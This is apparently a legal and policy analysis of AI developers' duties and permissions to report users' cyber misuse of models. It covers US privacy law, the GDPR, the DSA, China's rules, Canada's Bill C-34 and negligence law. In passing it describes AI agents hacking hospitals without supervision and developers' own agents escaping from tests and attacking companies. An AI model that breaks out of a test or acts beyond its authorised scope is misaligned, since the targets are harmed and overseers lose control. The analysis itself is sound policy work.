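| Consent | Yes | Yes | Most reports, if the terms of service are clear |
| Protecting the provider's own rights or property | Yes | Yes | Fraud, stolen logins and attacks on the developer |
| Danger of death or serious physical injury | Yes, to a government body | Yes, to a government body | Attacks that still threaten lives |
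| Apparent crime that the provider came across inadvertently | Yes, to law enforcement | No | Rarely, because developers look for misuse deliberately |
| Recipient is not a government body | No | Yes | Warning a victim |

Consent is the most useful of these. In a privacy suit in August 2026, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms saying the company might disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A developer that reported a hacker would make the same argument, but a judge might doubt that a user who accepted a general clause in a long document had consented to being reported to the state.

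Someone who steals a customer's login never agreed to the terms. But the SCA accepts a subscriber's consent for a remote computing service, so the developer could ask the customer, who has good reason to agree.

The SCA also allows disclosure with the consent of a message's "addressee or intended recipient". If a user's prompt is a message to the developer, the developer could itself consent to disclosing it, and users would have almost no protection. Courts have accepted a similar argument about websites. The argument is less convincing for AI under Pell and Salgado's account, which treats a prompt as data that a user uploads for processing.

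The exception for rights or property covers disclosures that protect the provider rather than the public. It fits a report about someone who used stolen API keys to run up another customer's bill, or who tried to copy the model's weights. It fits a report about an attack on a hospital less well. The developer could argue that reporting the attack protects it from a penalty for failing to report, but accepting that argument would make every state reporting law an exception to a federal privacy law.

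The emergency exception and the states' 24-hour rule both concern a danger of death or serious physical injury, so a developer that must alert the police within 24 hours can normally give them the prompts and the user's name as well. The exception requires only a good-faith belief that the danger exists, which protects a developer that turns out to be wrong. It doesn't cover financial danger, and it usually doesn't cover the fuller report to the state, which may come two weeks after the danger has passed.

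### Is a state reporting duty an exception?

A state reporting duty probably does not create an exception to the SCA. Section 2702 has no general exception for disclosures that state law requires, and federal law prevails where the two conflict. Congress wrote an exception for reports of child sexual abuse material, which suggests that it adds an exception when it wants mandatory reports to include customers' data. Section 2702 also allows disclosures under section 2703, but section 2703 covers warrants, court orders and subpoenas, not standing duties to report.

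A developer that relied on SB 53 would still have a defense. The SCA protects a company that relied in good faith on a "statutory authorization", and the developer could argue that a state law requiring a report counts as one.

California's report avoids most of the problem, because its "short and plain statement" of the incident does not require a name or a quotation.

A report that doesn't quote a prompt may still disclose its contents, because federal law defines contents to include any information about a communication's "substance, purport, or meaning". The sentence "a user told our model to shut down a hospital's computers" arguably discloses contents because it paraphrases a prompt. Removing the user's name does not change this, because the SCA protects what people wrote whether or not the report identifies them.

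The developer can reduce the risk by describing the harm, the model's actions and the developer's own conclusions. Facts it learned from the hospital or the press are not customers' communications. A lawsuit over one general sentence seems unlikely, particularly if the terms of service warned users about such reports.

The EU code conflicts more sharply with the SCA, because a signatory's root-cause analysis must cover the inputs that led to the incident. The SCA allows a company to disclose contents to a foreign government under an order covered by an agreement with the United States, but not in a report the company files without such an order. The code permits redactions required by EU law but not those required by American law. An American developer that wants to include a user's prompts therefore needs clear consent in its terms. It has more freedom to share account records, because the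 SCA restricts their disclosure to governmental entities and defines those as American ones only.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, provides a better basis for sharing technical details. It is separate from the agency CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act lets private organizations voluntarily share threat information with the federal government and one another. Companies can also share it with state governments.

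The law applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the SCA. It covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the flaw an attacker exploited, the server that controls the attacker's malware or a method of defeating a security control. An attacker's prompt could qualify if it reveals such a method. Before sharing, a company must remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

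These rules work very well for warning a victim. A developer could send a hospital the stolen password that an agent used, even though the password appeared in the contents of a customer's requests. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes how the law protects companies from liability when they share information under its terms, and how it limits regulators' use of what they receive.

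The law is a weaker basis for sharing a full state incident report. Sharing under it is voluntary and must be for a cybersecurity purpose, such as protecting a computer system, but a report filed long after an attack may serve mainly to satisfy a regulator. The attacker's name and payment card are also rarely necessary to describe the threat.

The law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. It originally expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. One renewal, signed on 3 February 2026, applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's article *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A funding bill, described in DiMolfetta's (2026) *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, set the current expiry date.

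The ten-year renewal that infrastructure operators want is stuck in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the law lapses, it will still protect what companies shared before then. Congress could again renew it retroactively, but a developer deciding whether to send its logs during the lapse could not count on that.

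### When a company becomes the state's agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so a developer doesn't violate it by reading its own logs and reporting what it finds. But if the government compels or strongly encourages a company to search, courts may treat the company as the government's agent. The search might then require a warrant, and a criminal defendant could ask the court to exclude the evidence. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken By ECSPs To Rout Out* adds that companies acting at officials' direction may face civil suits for damages.

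The closest precedent is the federal duty to report child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the U.S. Code (*Reporting requirements of providers*, 2022) requires an online provider to report such material as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining "actual knowledge" of it. Reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a federally funded clearinghouse. Park (2025), in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes this as "Mandatory Reporting, Not Mandatory Searching", because the section does not require providers to monitor users or scan for the material.

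Courts have relied on that distinction. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) described Google's scanning as voluntary, although Google must report what it finds. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had rejected a defendant's claim that federal law made Google the government's agent, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW holds that ESP was not acting as government agent* (2026). The defendant argued that several statutes encouraged Google to scan, but the court found this was not enough. The Second Circuit similarly found no "significant encouragement" from NCMEC, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken By ECSPs To Rout Out*.

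The state AI laws also require reports without requiring searches, so a developer that monitors its users by choice should remain a private actor. A defendant would have one counterargument if a large developer had promised in its SB 53 framework to scan conversations for hacking, because California can penalize the developer for breaking that promise. The state would answer that the company chose to make the promise and can change it.

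A law that ordered developers to scan would be much riskier. In *Skinner* (1989), the US Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches, including tests that federal rules authorized but did not require. Those optional tests counted because the government had removed legal barriers to the testing and made clear that it wanted the results.

After a lawful private search, officials can generally examine without a warrant whatever the company's staff have already viewed, but appeals courts disagree about files that only software has checked. The Ninth Circuit requires a warrant to open them, while the Fifth and Sixth do not, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment*. Those cases involved software that matched files to known abuse images. A classifier's score for a suspicious conversation is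 much less certain than such a match, so police would have a weaker case for reading the conversation without a warrant. A developer that hopes for a prosecution should have an employee read the relevant exchanges before sending them.

Consent in the terms of service doesn't remove this problem. The law firm ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (March 2026) reported a ruling that the Fourth Amendment still limits the government's access to a user's files even if the user agreed to let the provider scan them. The amendment matters less for attackers abroad because it generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States.

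A very broad reporting duty could also violate the developer's own rights. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City ordinance that would have required Airbnb to hand over data on its hosts every month, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. SB 53 requires far less information, and only after a rare event.

### Legal grounds in the EU

Under the GDPR, a developer needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 to disclose personal data. Two of these bases could support reporting a user.

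Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows processing of personal data that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation. The reporting duty in Article 55 of the AI Act is such an obligation, and it requires "relevant information". A developer can therefore include personal data if the report would not make sense without it. The attacker's name will rarely meet that test, because the AI Office supervises models and does not prosecute attackers. The voluntary code is good evidence of what Article 55 requires, though it is not itself a legal obligation.

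The legal obligation in Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR must come from EU or member-state law, so a developer cannot rely on that provision to send a European user's details to Cal OES, even if its duty under SB 53 is clear.

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows a company to process personal data for a legitimate interest if the processing is necessary and the person's interests do not outweigh the company's. Recital 50 supports using this basis to tell the authorities about a possible crime. But in a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle claim an interest in helping the police fight crime when doing so is unrelated to its business.

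The recital and the ruling can be partly reconciled. The recital mentions individual cases and cases linked to the same crime, while the court was considering Meta's large-scale collection of users' data. A developer that refers one hacker to the police, partly to protect its own service, has a reasonable argument that privacy law allows the referral, but it would struggle to defend a program that sent the police every suspicious account.

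Article 10 of the GDPR also restricts data about criminal offences, which a company may process only under official control or if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. It is less clear whether the article covers mere suspicion, though a report that names someone as the author of a cyberattack comes close to an accusation. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention personal data, so it is doubtful that it authorizes this processing. National laws vary. Dutch law, for example, lets a company process such data to protect itself from crimes against it or its staff, which would cover a stolen API key more easily than an attack on a third party such as a hospital.

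Data minimization requires the developer to leave out anything the report does not need. Replacing the user's name with a random case number helps, but the number remains personal data for the developer, which can look up the name. In a 2025 judgment, the Court of Justice held that such data may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the person. A prompt in the report could still identify the user if it mentions a nickname or an employer.

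### Telling the user, and telling foreign authorities

The GDPR requires a developer to tell users in advance which kinds of recipients may receive their data. A privacy policy can do this, so the developer does not have to notify the suspect of each report. But a user who asks is normally entitled to know exactly who received the data. National law can restrict that right to protect an investigation; without such a restriction, a suspect could discover the report by asking. The SCA does not require notice of a voluntary disclosure.

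EU law also restricts sending a European user's data to an American authority. The EU treats US companies that join a certification scheme as safe recipients, but the scheme does not cover Cal OES or the FBI. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's demand does not by itself justify a transfer unless an international agreement supports it. The developer would have to use one of the exceptions in Article 49, such as the one for important reasons of public interest that EU or national law recognizes. Fighting cybercrime probably qualifies in a serious case, but European regulators want companies to use these exceptions sparingly. A report to Cal OES that identifies nobody avoids the issue.

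### Describing an attack or naming a suspect

Regulators mostly need to know what the model did and why the safeguards failed, while the police need to know who misused it. If a developer puts both into one document, regulators receive personal data they don't need, the police receive technical detail they don't need, and any mistake about the suspect reaches more people.

Developers are likely to report some innocent people, because a reported account may belong to the victim of a stolen API key or to a hired security tester. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a similar mistake, in which Google reported a father for child abuse material over photographs of his young son taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

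*18 U.S.C. § 2258B* protects providers that report child abuse material from most claims arising from those reports, including when they make an honest mistake, with exceptions for misconduct such as actual malice. SB 53 has no equivalent. A developer would have to rely on general American defamation law, which often protects honest reports to authorities but gives less protection to a developer that ignores obvious signs that someone stole the account.

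In the EU, a wrongly accused person can claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR. The developer must also keep personal data accurate and normally has to pass corrections on to everyone who received the data. If it reports an account to the AI Office and later learns that the account belonged to a victim, it must tell the Office. SB 53 does not require developers to send such corrections.

A developer can avoid many of these errors by reporting that the activity came from "an account registered to" a customer, instead of calling the customer the attacker. It could also ask the customer about the activity before reporting it, unless that might alert a criminal.

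### Promises to business customers

Developers often agree to keep business customers' data confidential. These contracts usually allow disclosures required by law, which would cover a mandatory report but not a voluntary one. A developer may therefore be freer to report a catastrophe than a smaller attack that no law requires it to report, unless it has negotiated a broader exception.

Under European law, a developer that handles a customer's personal data as a processor must follow the customer's instructions unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. Article 55 can create such a requirement, in which case the developer must tell the customer about it before processing the data, unless the law prohibits this on important public-interest grounds. SB 53 is a California law, so it does not release the developer from the customer's instructions.

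If the developer decides on its own to send a customer's logs to the police, it becomes a controller for that disclosure and needs its own legal basis. This could matter when the suspect is the customer's employee, because telling the customer might warn the attacker. In the United States, the customer may be able to lift the Stored Communications Act's restriction on disclosure by consenting as the subscriber, even if the employee objects.

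### One report in two versions

In the earlier example, a criminal left an AI agent to attack a group of hospitals, contributing to 55 deaths and serious injuries. We assume here that the user lives in Spain, the SCA covers the developer, the developer's terms clearly allow reports to authorities, and Congress has renewed the 2015 information-sharing law.

The developer writes a version that identifies nobody, then considers what it could add.

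| Field | Without personal data | Possible addition | US basis for the addition | EU basis for the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 to 3 March | Time of each login | Consent | Article 6(1)(c), if the times help explain the incident |
| Why it qualifies | An unsupervised agent contributed to 55 deaths and serious injuries | The user's opening instruction | Consent | Article 6(1)(c), as evidence of the model's role |
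| Description | The agent entered hospital networks through a software flaw and shut down computers | Prompts that got past the safeguards | Consent, or the 2015 law for prompts that reveal the method | Article 6(1)(c), with names removed |
| Internal use | No | None | None needed | None needed |
| Attacker | One outside account, now banned | Name, email address and payment details | Consent, or the emergency exception while lives are in danger | Doubtful: Article 6(1)(f), subject to Article 10 |
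| Connection | Left out | IP addresses | The 2015 law or consent | Article 6(1)(f), if they help others block the attack |
| Victims | A group of hospitals | Patients' names from stolen files | Leave out | Leave out: sensitive health data that the report does not need |

The first four fields of the version without personal data satisfy SB 53. The GDPR should not restrict that version if its recipients cannot identify anyone from it. Under the SCA, the developer can take the date, the harm and the victims from the hospitals' public statements, and can answer the question about internal use from its own knowledge. The description, the claim that the agent was unsupervised and the line about the account draw on customer data, so consent is the safest basis for disclosing them. In the EU, Article 55 requires the developer to report the same facts to the AI Office.

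The developer should send Cal OES only this version, because the user lives in Spain and SB 53 does not justify transferring European personal data. The developer can also give the AI Office the prompts and the opening instruction, but it should keep the user's name out of both reports.

On 2 March, when an analyst saw that the agent had shut down hospital computers, the SCA's emergency exception would have let the developer give American police the user's name and prompts immediately. The GDPR would probably have allowed this too, because patients' lives were at risk. By 4 April, when the report to Cal OES is due, the emergency is over, and police will normally need a warrant to get the conversations.

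## What other laws can compel a report?

Several laws that don't depend on compute thresholds can also require a report of cyber misuse, or might soon. China requires AI providers to report users who break the law. Hosting services in the EU must tell the police about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. Canada's Parliament is considering guidelines on when a chatbot company should call the police, and British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not calling them.

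### China: users who break the law

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act against that user, for instance by warning them, limiting features or ending the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report to "the relevant competent departments". The article separately requires providers to remove and report illegal content.

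Nearly any cyberattack would qualify. The article sets no minimum harm, and "illegal activities" includes offences too minor for a criminal court. The duty would apply whether or not a person supervised the model, and even if the attack failed. A provider would have to report both the gang that stole $2 billion in the earlier example and a teenager who used a chatbot to break into a classmate's email.

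The article is much less specific about the report itself, with no deadline, list of required contents or named office to receive it. Article 16 divides supervision among several bodies, including the police and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A report about hacking would most naturally go to the police. As in California, the word "discovers" leaves it unclear how much a company must know.

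The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Anthropic does not offer Claude there, so Article 14 would not have required it to report the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Article 14 probably also does not cover a Chinese developer's service for customers abroad. If someone downloads a Chinese model's weights and runs them privately, there is no provider to make a report.

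It is hard to tell how often providers report hackers under Article 14, because such reports are not normally public. The CAC's published enforcement figures mostly concern content and non-compliant products. In June 2025, for example, it announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The reporting duty is also dangerous because Chinese law prohibits much political speech, so providers can be required to report dissidents as well as hackers.

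Later Chinese rules add deadlines, mainly for victims. Since 1 November 2025, organizations must report serious cyber incidents on their own networks. An operator of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, and an ordinary company must tell the provincial branch of the CAC within four hours. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A developer must report such an attack on its own systems. If its user attacks someone else, the victim reports under these rules and the developer reports under Article 14.

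### The EU: suspected crimes that threaten life or safety

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, applies to hosting services of every size. If a hosting service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons", it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. That state can be where the crime happens or where the suspect or victim is. If the service can't identify the state, it can report to Europol, the EU's police agency, or to the police where it is established.

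Article 18 requires a report much earlier than the AI laws do. Suspicion is enough, and the crime can be over, under way or likely to happen. In the earlier hospital example, if Article 18 applied and the user lived in Spain, the developer would have had to tell the Spanish police promptly once its analyst saw the shutdown. The analyst saw it a week before the reporting period under the EU code began, and at least 18 days before the American reporting periods began.

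An Article 18 report also differs in content because, according to the act's recitals, it should include the information needed to locate and identify the user. That would give the developer a firmer basis under the GDPR for naming a suspect than it has when it reports to the AI Office.

### Is an AI service a hosting service?

The DSA defines hosting as storing information provided by a user at that user's request. A chatbot that saves conversations and uploaded files so that the user can return to them fits this definition reasonably well. The developer could argue that storage is incidental to its service of generating text, and that the model's replies do not come from the user. But the user does provide the prompts and files, and these may be enough to reveal a crime.

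The case for applying Article 18 to an API is weaker. A developer that keeps API requests for 30 days to look for abuse stores them for its own purposes, not at the customer's request. If it keeps no requests, it stores nothing. Article 18 may therefore apply when a criminal asks for help in a chat window but not when one runs an agent through the API, although the agent can do far more damage.

Article 18 applies more clearly to cloud companies. A company that rents out servers is a hosting service even if a customer uses them to run an open-weight model. If the company's staff learn that the model is attacking a hospital, the company must report its suspicion, even though it did not develop the model and has no reporting duty under the AI Act.

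### Which cyberattacks would qualify?

An attack on a hospital, a water plant or an air traffic system could threaten people's safety. The recitals give terrorism as an example of a relevant crime, and the EU's definition of terrorist offences includes some attacks on the computer systems of critical infrastructure.

Most theft and espionage would not qualify. The theft of card records in 2026, for example, endangered nobody's life. A much smaller theft might qualify if the thief was after a women's shelter's address list. The card thieves also claimed to control home car chargers, and that might require a report if the developer suspected they would use the chargers to start fires.

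The DSA does not impose a general duty to monitor users, so a company that never looks at its stored chats may never learn of anything it would have to report under Article 18. National regulators enforce that article against most companies. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 3 percent under the AI Act's rules for model developers.

### Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

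On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over repeated descriptions of gun violence. Its employees had discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

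British Columbia sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The suit also asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

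British Columbia has no clear reporting statute to rely on in its lawsuit against OpenAI. It alleges unsafe product design and negligence, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing law required OpenAI to report. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, apologized in April for not reporting, but his apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty to do so.

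The families of seven people killed or injured filed similar lawsuits in April, and people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

Canadians disagreed about how the law should change. The Government of British Columbia (2026) asked the federal government for "clear reporting thresholds" that would apply to all AI companies. Lee reports in *british columbia is suing openai* that Ujjal Dosanjh, a former provincial attorney general, wanted the province to pass its own mandatory reporting law. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposed using a revived online harms bill for this purpose.

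Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on notifying the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will commit an act causing death or serious bodily harm to another person.

These guidelines would describe when a company "should" notify the police, so the bill would not require companies to report. It would require each large chatbot service to give the Commission a safety plan describing its criteria, "if any", for notifying police and how many notifications it had made. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so, although it would then have to defend that choice in public.

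The bill's requirements for the conversation itself are stricter. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

Parliament has not passed the bill. In early December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

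### Would the Canadian bill reach cyberattacks?

The guidelines could cover a cyberattack only if it might kill or seriously injure someone. A plan to disable a hospital's ventilators would meet that test, but a plan to empty a bank's accounts would not, whatever the amount. The bill also mentions serious disruption of essential services, but only in defining content that incites violence, which chatbots must try not to produce. That definition does not affect when a company should call the police.

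The guidelines also apply only to an act that someone "will" commit, so they would not cover an attack that a developer learned of after it had ended, unless the attacker seemed likely to attack again.

Many of the tools that attackers prefer may fall outside the bill. It defines a chatbot service as a publicly accessible system that converses in a human-like way and can simulate a sustained relationship, such as friendship. ChatGPT probably meets this definition. It is less clear that a coding agent does, and even less clear that a bare API does. Like the DSA, the bill does not require companies to search for harmful content.

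### Could negligence law require a warning?

American negligence law generally does not require anyone to warn a stranger about a danger that another person poses. The main exception applies when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which can mean warning that person.

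OpenAI denies that it has a duty like a therapist's. In its request to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, unsealed in part on 7 December, it argues that no law required it to tell the police about the shooter's conversations.

A hospital suing an AI developer over a cyberattack would have a stronger case in some respects than the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. Suppose a developer's analyst sees an agent inside a named hospital's network and the developer tells nobody. The victim is identifiable, a warning would take little effort, and the hospital could act on it within hours. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened almost eight months after OpenAI banned the account, which makes it harder to prove that a report would have prevented it.

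The hospital could also argue that it does not need to show a special relationship. A company whose own conduct helps create a danger owes ordinary care to the people it endangers, and here the developer's model carried out the break-in. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times, whereas the model in the hospital's case did not refuse to copy the files.

A 2016 federal appeals decision offers limited support for this argument. The Ninth Circuit allowed a woman to sue a modeling website for failing to warn her that two men were using it to find victims. It held that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what users post, did not bar her claim, but it did not decide whether the website had a duty to warn her.

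The developer could cite a 2019 decision of the same court. A man died after buying drugs from someone he met on a social network, and the court found that the network owed him no duty because it had neither created the risk nor had a special relationship with him. A hospital that has never used the developer's model has even less of a relationship with the developer. A therapist also knows each patient, whereas a developer may have hundreds of millions of users and many false alarms. A broad duty could lead the developer to send so many warnings that recipients ignored them.

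OpenAI also argues that "conversations with AI" deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). That argument is weaker for an agent that breaks into a computer, because its commands do more than express ideas.

For most cyberattacks, the kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because California courts generally do not allow negligence claims for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. A hospital whose patients were hurt could get past this rule more easily than a company that lost trade secrets or a week of sales.

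A duty to warn is therefore most plausible when a developer knows that its model is attacking a particular victim and that people could be hurt. The developer would have to warn the victim, which none of the frontier AI laws requires. But the duty would have no filing deadline or regulator, and a court would normally enforce it only after the harm had happened.

The Tumbler Ridge cases may not settle the question. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI has asked the American court to send the cases to Canada, where much of the evidence is. A Canadian court would not decide what California law requires in later cases.

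### The user's conduct or the scale of harm

Under the American frontier AI laws, the duty to report depends mostly on the scale of harm. Under the EU AI Act it depends mostly on the kind of harm, and under China's Article 14 it depends entirely on what the user does. Article 18 of the DSA, the Canadian guidelines and a duty to warn consider both the user's conduct and the harm, since they apply when dangerous conduct threatens at least one person.

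Laws that focus on conduct can apply before anyone is hurt, but they may not cover a case where a developer's agents escape from a test and attack a company. There is then no user to report and perhaps no crime, since nobody intended the attack. Only negligence law avoids this problem, because the developer itself created the danger.

The table assumes that each law is in force and covers the service involved.

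| Law | A gang supervises an agent that steals $2 billion | A user's agent shuts down hospital computers, with no known injuries | A developer's own agents break into a company and do little damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American state AI laws | No report | No report | Usually no report |
| EU AI Act | Probably a report | No report yet | Uncertain |
| China, Article 14 | Report | Report | No report: no user |
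| DSA, Article 18 | No report: no threat to safety | Report to the police | Probably no report: no suspected crime |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | No recommendation | Police notification probably recommended | No recommendation |
| US negligence law | Probably no duty to warn | Possibly a duty to warn the hospital | Possibly a duty to warn the company |

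## Should more attacks be reportable?

Most proposals to widen the reporting laws respond to attacks by AI agents during tests in 2026. They would do less about misuse, because few would change the rule that excludes attacks a person supervises. The case for covering more misuse depends on how many reports officials would receive and what they could do with them.

### The case for reporting before harm

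Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty to report only mass deaths or enormous losses produces little new information, because the public would hear about these disasters anyway. They want companies to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. For other events, they would base the duty on how much the event would change officials' understanding of the risk. An event might qualify if it was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security.

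Under that test, Anthropic would probably have had to report the 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work, but it might not have to report the twentieth campaign of the same kind. Arnold and Llerena accept this because they expect some events to matter less once officials understand them well. They therefore want to give an agency narrow power to revise the list by regulation. Without such regulations, the test would be hard to apply because a company would have to guess what officials don't already know.

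They would also match the length of a report to the seriousness of the event. A company would send a short notice about a wide range of incidents and a detailed account of only a few. A company still fighting an attack could send the notice first and the details later. Agencies would also need powers to investigate, because officials often can't tell what to ask until something has gone wrong.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September 2026, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases and for checks that developers fix what failed. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source. These last two measures would help more with misuse,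 because without them a hospital may never learn which developer's model an intruder used.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

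OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition sets no minimum loss, and the word "could" means it would cover some near misses. But it appears to require both the bypass and the compromise, so it might not cover an agent that shut down a power plant without reading anything confidential. The definition would not cover customers' misuse of released models.

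The request was also mainly for a duty to monitor. Monitoring would help a developer notice an escape like the one in July, but officials would learn of the escape only if the legislature also lowered the reporting threshold.

Critics suspected that the request served OpenAI's interests. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often can't. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI gets to advertise how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for slowing down.

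Kimura's objection has some force against mandatory monitoring, which requires staff and computing power. It is much weaker against a duty to report, because a short notice costs little and only companies that train very large models would have to send one. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. Bills that had not passed lapsed when the two-year session ended, so an amendment now has to be introduced as a new bill.

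A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers the act covers, not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

### The case for a narrow law

Cal OES's defense of the present threshold does not justify excluding a theft of $900 million. The agency told Mission Local that the act is not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Few reformers would disagree, since a state office would learn little from a report about an ordinary phishing attack that had nothing to do with the company's models.

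Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives a fuller defense, though it seems to date from late 2025, before the attacks of 2026. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises the act for basing its rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. It also worries that required filings could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides important information.

The first of these arguments now partly supports a wider trigger, because AI-assisted intrusions are demonstrated risks and reports about them describe actual events. The foundation also expected incident reports to give lawmakers the facts they need to refine the law, but that won't happen if almost no incidents qualify. Its concern about sludge is harder to answer because the amount of sludge depends on how many reports a new trigger would produce.

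### Four possible triggers

A legislature could require a report when someone attempts an attack, when a model shows a new dangerous ability, or when a developer confirms that an attacker broke into a system. Or it could require regular totals instead of reports on individual attacks. The table applies each option to the cases described earlier and assumes that the developer noticed them.

| Trigger | What it would have captured | What it would miss | Likely volume |
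|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attack on a real organization | The 2025 espionage and extortion, the 2026 card theft and the attack on Hugging Face | Preparation before a target is chosen | Possibly hundreds of reports a year from one company |
| New capability shown | The espionage campaign, probably the extortion, and the attack on Hugging Face | Harmful attacks that use familiar methods, perhaps including the card theft | Few |
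| Confirmed intrusion | All four cases | Near misses, and break-ins whose result the developer can't see | Fewer than for attempts |
| Periodic totals | All four cases, but only as numbers | Early warnings and most details | Four filings a year, if quarterly |

The capability trigger follows most closely from Arnold and Llerena's reasoning and would produce the fewest reports, though it is a poor guide to harm. A gang that shuts down a hospital with a two-year-old technique has shown no new capability, but the hospital needs help just as urgently.

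A confirmed intrusion is easier to recognize. In the earlier hospital example, an analyst saw on 2 March that an unsupervised agent had shut down hospital computers. If a confirmed intrusion had started a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due on 5 March. Under New York's law, it was due on 23 March, after officials had announced 55 deaths and serious injuries. This trigger would also apply whether or not a human supervised the model, so it would cover the gang that stole $2 billion.

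The main weakness of a duty to report successful attacks is that developers often can't tell whether an attack succeeded. A rule could address this by requiring a report when the logs give reasonable grounds to believe that an attacker entered a real organization's systems. The developer would not need to know the loss or the attacker's identity. Some reports would turn out to describe attacks on practice networks, and the developer could correct those later.

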